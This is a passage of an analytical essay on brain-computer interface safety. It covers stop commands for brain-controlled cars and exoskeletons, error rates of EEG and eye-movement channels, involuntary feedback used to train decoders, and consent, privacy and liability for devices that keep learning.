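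With the real car, the evaluators also counted a collision whenever the safety driver took over as the car was about to hit a dangerous obstacle. The safety driver sat in the car and could intervene by holding down the brake, or end remote control by engaging the electronic parking brake. Software limited the car to 4 miles an hour. The team had to switch on remote control locally before the participant could drive, and kept other traffic and pedestrians off the course.

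His own means of stopping the real car was weaker, because he had to slow it with the same imagined thumb movement that steered it. The speed apparently stayed constant while the red marker was between the two zones, so doing nothing would not have stopped the car.

Zou and colleagues also decoded an imagined click of his left index finger as a command to brake to a full stop, but used it only in simulation. In one test, obstacles appeared in front of a virtual car that steered itself. He braked in time for all 400 or so, after 0.34 seconds on average, and clicked wrongly in only about 0.3% of the intervals without an obstacle. If each interval lasted two seconds, that would mean a false stop about every 11 minutes. A stop command's error rate in one task is a poor guide to its error rate in another. In a simpler test with the same finger, his score for avoiding false clicks was only 68%,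 partly because clicks that came too early counted against him.

Even if the decoder had made no errors, the car would have taken about 1.7 seconds to respond to an obstacle, given the delay in the mock town and the participant's reaction time in the simulation. In that time the car would travel 3 metres at 4 miles an hour and 22 metres at 30 miles an hour. The safety driver's brake did not depend on the decoder or the internet connection.

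### Stop commands that do not depend on the decoder

The signals for the click and the thumb movement came from the same electrodes. If a connector broke, as one did in the marmoset experiment, the car could swerve and the driver could lose the ability to brake at the same time.

Several research groups have combined eye movements with brain signals to control a device. Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014) added electrooculography (EOG), which measures the voltages that eye movements produce, to a brain-controlled hand exoskeleton to make it safer and more reliable (*Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*). In Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues (2020), *Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction*, four men with tetraplegia and eight healthy people closed two on-screen exoskeletons with brain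 signals and released them with eye movements. Researchers have since used the method with a real exoskeleton, for people with tetraplegia in *The Berlin Bimanual Test for Tetraplegia (BeBiTT)* and for stroke survivors in *The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)*. In both, a sideways eye movement opens the hand or stops it from closing unintentionally.

This protects the user when the software misreads a brain signal, but the two channels are only partly independent. In the tetraplegia study, one amplifier recorded both signals and one program classified them, so a flat battery or a software crash could disable both.

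*Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* gives error rates for each kind of signal. The software detected 64.7% of intended brain commands and 94.3% of intended eye commands, with false-alarm rates of 17.0% and 5.7%. Suppose a designer used both signals as stop commands, with the same error rates and independent errors:

| What stops the device | Missed stops | False stops |
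|---|---|---|
| Brain signal alone | 35.3% | 17.0% |
| Eye movement alone | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Either signal | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Both signals together | 39.0% | 1.0% |

Accepting either signal misses the fewest stops, but the device would halt so often that the user might switch the stop function off. Adding a poor channel to a good one can thus make the whole system worse. A designer would do better to look for a second channel with few false alarms, and each candidate has its own weaknesses:

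| Channel | Possible cause of a false stop | Possible cause of a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways eye movement | The user looks at someone coming in | Disease weakens the eye muscles |
| Puff of breath | A cough or sigh | The user has food in their mouth or depends on a ventilator |
| Small movement of the face or neck | A spasm, or chewing | The muscle tires or becomes paralysed |
| Carer's switch | The carer misjudges a movement the user wants | The carer is in another room |
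| Automatic limit | A sensor mistakes a napkin for a face | The sensors cannot detect the danger |

The best channel can also change as a disease progresses. *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* follows a woman whose control of an eye-gaze device had deteriorated about two and a half years after she received her implant. She later stopped using the device, and eventually she could voluntarily move only the corner of her mouth, which she used to answer yes-or-no questions. Anyone who relies on an eye or muscle movement to stop a machine therefore needs regular tests of that movement and a replacement for it before it fails.

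The man in Card and colleagues' study starts and stops the brain-controlled cursor by looking at an on-screen button for half a second to a second. On day 563 after his implant surgery, the researchers added a way for carers to operate the interface with an ordinary mouse if the eye tracker failed. From day 565, the software also paused the cursor automatically whenever he looked at the interface's own screen, which prevented stray clicks on his computer. This arrangement works well for a computer, where a few seconds' delay rarely hurts anyone, but a robot arm near a face needs a faster stop.

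Another approach is to let the device move only while it receives a continuous "go" signal. A broken connector then stops the device instead of leaving the user unable to stop it. However, this causes more false stops, because the device halts whenever the user's attention lapses or the software misses the signal. The "go" signal should come from outside the decoder, since a faulty decoder could keep producing it.

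Stopping is not always safe. An exoskeleton hand that opens when stopped may drop a cup of hot tea, and a wheelchair that halts on a level crossing puts its user in more danger than one that keeps going. Designers have to choose a safe response to a stop command for each situation, such as holding the cup still or clearing the crossing first. Because the device may keep moving after the user tells it to stop, it needs to show that it has received the command.

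### Feedback the user did not decide to give

Unlike a stop command, an error-related potential is involuntary. A critic that uses this signal could therefore penalise a movement, and the decoder could change, before the user has had time to think.

A user startled by a sensible detour might approve of it a moment later, but by then the decoder would have learned to avoid it. Reward signals can also conflict with a user's considered choice. A user who has decided to eat less sugar may still react with pleasure when the arm reaches for cake, and a critic that detects this pleasure would train the arm to bring more cake.

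*Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of interfaces that turn brain activity into language, distinguishes executory control, which is deciding whether and when to release speech, from guidance control, which is shaping how it comes out. With an arm that learns from ErrPs, a user can have executory control over the movement, because he can stop it, but not over the feedback that his reaction sends.

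Zou and colleagues suggest using involuntary signals in a future car that tracks its driver's attention through the implant. If attention dropped, the car would warn the driver and strengthen its safety controls, and might also switch to autonomous driving. This could prevent accidents, but the car might also take control from a driver wrongly classified as inattentive, so the driver would need a way to correct the software.

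These reactions may also be private. If the arm offers a spoonful of soup and the man recoils, his response may concern the arm, the soup or the person who made it. A year of such responses, combined with times and camera images, could suggest how he feels about each of his carers. The decoder needs only a rating of the movement, so a cautious designer could discard the brain recording once the critic has rated it, but investigators could then no longer check whether the critic was wrong.

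In Card and colleagues' study of a speech interface, the participant used the system at home without researchers for about six months before he got privacy controls. He began using it this way on day 281. According to the study's log of updates, he got a privacy mode, in which the system saves no data, on day 462, and the option to turn off speech detection on day 484. Outside privacy mode, the researchers saved the data from all sessions and used them to train later speech decoders.

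The user has to switch privacy mode on before he speaks, so it cannot help with a remark he later regrets. This is a greater problem for evaluative signals, because people rarely know in advance that they will have a reaction they would rather keep to themselves.

### Confirmation, a record and an undo

A system could ask the user to confirm a detected reaction before the decoder learns from it. This would let him overrule his first response and remove many of the critic's errors. In the earlier example, where the decoder and critic were each 90% accurate, 100 movements led to 18 penalties, half of them false. If the system asked only about these 18, and the user answered correctly 95% of the time, about one in 20 of the remaining penalties would be false.

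A user who can answer this reliably could instead rate every movement, which would make the critic unnecessary. The critic would still reduce the number of questions from 100 to 18, although it would miss one of the ten mistakes. The feeding arm makes 120 movements a day, so the user would get about 22 questions, which would take under four minutes at ten seconds each.

The objections to confirmation are stronger for conversation. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* points out that a confirmation step takes time and can interrupt the user's turn. Confirming each command is also impractical when a decoder issues many a second, so the user would have to confirm a whole movement instead. People can also confirm out of habit, or to please the person asking. The man in Card and colleagues' study said he had checked every sentence with a single mistake "after you told me how important this is". His checking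 was helpful, but his remark shows that the researchers influenced his feedback.

The strongest argument against requiring confirmation from every user is that it would exclude people who cannot answer reliably. A reasonable compromise would be to require it from everyone who can give it. For other users, the device could use unconfirmed reactions to adjust only minor settings, such as the arm's speed, within fixed limits.

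A visible record would let users find out what the device had learned. It has to describe behaviour, such as "the spoon now approaches more slowly from the left", because a list of changed weights would mean nothing to them. The arm could also demonstrate the old and new movements with an empty spoon. The record takes time to check and may leave out changes that appear only in unusual situations. It could also embarrass users if carers can read it, so users should decide who sees it.

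Undo is easier to justify because it takes none of the user's time until he needs it. To undo a faulty update, the software restores older weights. To undo the effect of a reaction, it also has to delete the stored feedback. The software should keep the newer version for a while, because an accidental "undo" could otherwise erase a week of useful learning.

### Consent to a device that keeps changing

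In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the Recommendation is not legally binding, but under it people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and their consent must be free and informed.

If a decoder updates every night, asking for full consent each time would soon become a formality. Consent given only once, before surgery, is also weak, because nobody can describe at that point what the decoder will have learned three years later. The user could instead agree in advance to updates within stated limits. The manufacturer would ask again before the device learned from a new kind of brain signal, took on a new task or sent data to someone new. The user would also need to be able to refuse an update and keep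 the old version, at least while it remained safe.

A person who depends on a device is less free to stop using it. From September 2020, the woman with ALS had a night mode for calling a carer, for example when she needed her airway cleared. Over the next 11 months, she used her implant for 20 to 24 hours a day. If a manufacturer had told her to accept new terms or lose the service, she could hardly have made a free choice. Even if she had only paused the device while she considered an update, she would have needed another way to call for help.

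The user may also have to give consent through the interface that the consent concerns. A decoder biased towards "yes" would then bias the answer towards installing its own update. As a safeguard, staff could ask the question in two opposite forms, such as "Shall we install it?" and "Shall we keep the old version?", and accept only consistent answers. A decoder that always produced "yes" would fail this check every time. If the interface misreads each answer 10% of the time, independently, it would misread both only 1% of the time. In 18% of cases the answers would conflict, and someone would have to ask again. It would be better still for the user to answer through another channel, as the woman did with the corner of her mouth.

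*The Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure by three national UNESCO commissions, says that states should protect neural data, for example by requiring an explicit opt-in or another legal basis before anyone collects, processes or shares them, except in life-threatening emergencies. UNESCO's Recommendation also covers other data that can reveal mental states, including eye tracking, so a device that used eye tracking instead of ErrPs would still be covered.

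The phrase "or another legal basis" leaves states considerable room, and the brochure does not settle who owns a record of someone's reactions. Ownership may also be the wrong protection, because people can sell what they own or give it up under pressure. Users need practical rights to see and delete the data, and to take labelled recordings to another manufacturer, whose decoder could learn from them. Research trials complicate this, because scientists are expected to share data so that others can check their results. Zou and colleagues plan to make their neural recordings available on publication. A participant might agree to share signals about thumb movements but not a record of what annoyed him.

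Work raises a similar problem. The man in Card and colleagues' study used his interface to keep a full-time job. According to the UNESCO brochure, states should prohibit employers from using neural data for purposes workers have not agreed to. Without such a rule, an employer who supplied the computer might learn how a worker's brain reacted to the boss's messages.

### Responsibility when several parts contributed

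Suppose a man wants his robot arm to put a cup of tea down on the left of the table. The decoder places his target slightly too far to the right, and the assistance software then pulls the arm towards a coaster it has detected there. The cup tips over and the tea scalds a visitor's hand.

With a detailed log, investigators could rerun the movement. They might find that the cup would have landed safely if either the decoder had been accurate or the assistant had done nothing. In that case both errors were necessary for the accident, and investigators cannot use the log to divide the blame into percentages. The log also records only the decoded command, so the man's own account may be the only evidence of what he intended, unless he gave a stop command through another channel.

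In its 2021 guidance on implanted interfaces, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider hazards that arise from use even when the device works to specification, including designs that lead users to miss or misunderstand information. If the stop button was outside the man's view while he watched the cup, the missed stop was at least partly a design fault, which weakens a manufacturer's argument that he should have stopped the arm. That argument is weaker still if the arm had learned the dangerous movement from reactions he never chose to give.

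People harmed by such a device should not have to work out which program failed before they receive help. Ms Feinholz of UNESCO told UN News (2025) that "humans have to be in the loop" and called for transparency and redress. The European product liability directive of 2024 will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and courts must consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer of a learning arm therefore cannot assume that its responsibility ends with the version it delivered.

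The user's sense of control is poor evidence of who caused an accident. Collier and colleagues found that people using a robot arm can feel less in control while performing better. A user might feel guilty about a movement the copilot chose, or feel innocent after steering carelessly because the copilot usually corrects him. The feeling still matters because a user who no longer feels that the arm's movements are his own may stop watching it, and would then be slower to use a stop command.

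A carer with a stop switch does not automatically become responsible either. The safety driver in the driving experiment had no other task and sat within reach of the brake. A wife who is cooking while the arm feeds her husband cannot watch it as closely. If the arm is safe only under constant supervision, the manufacturer has to tell the family before they accept it, and somebody has to pay for the supervisor.
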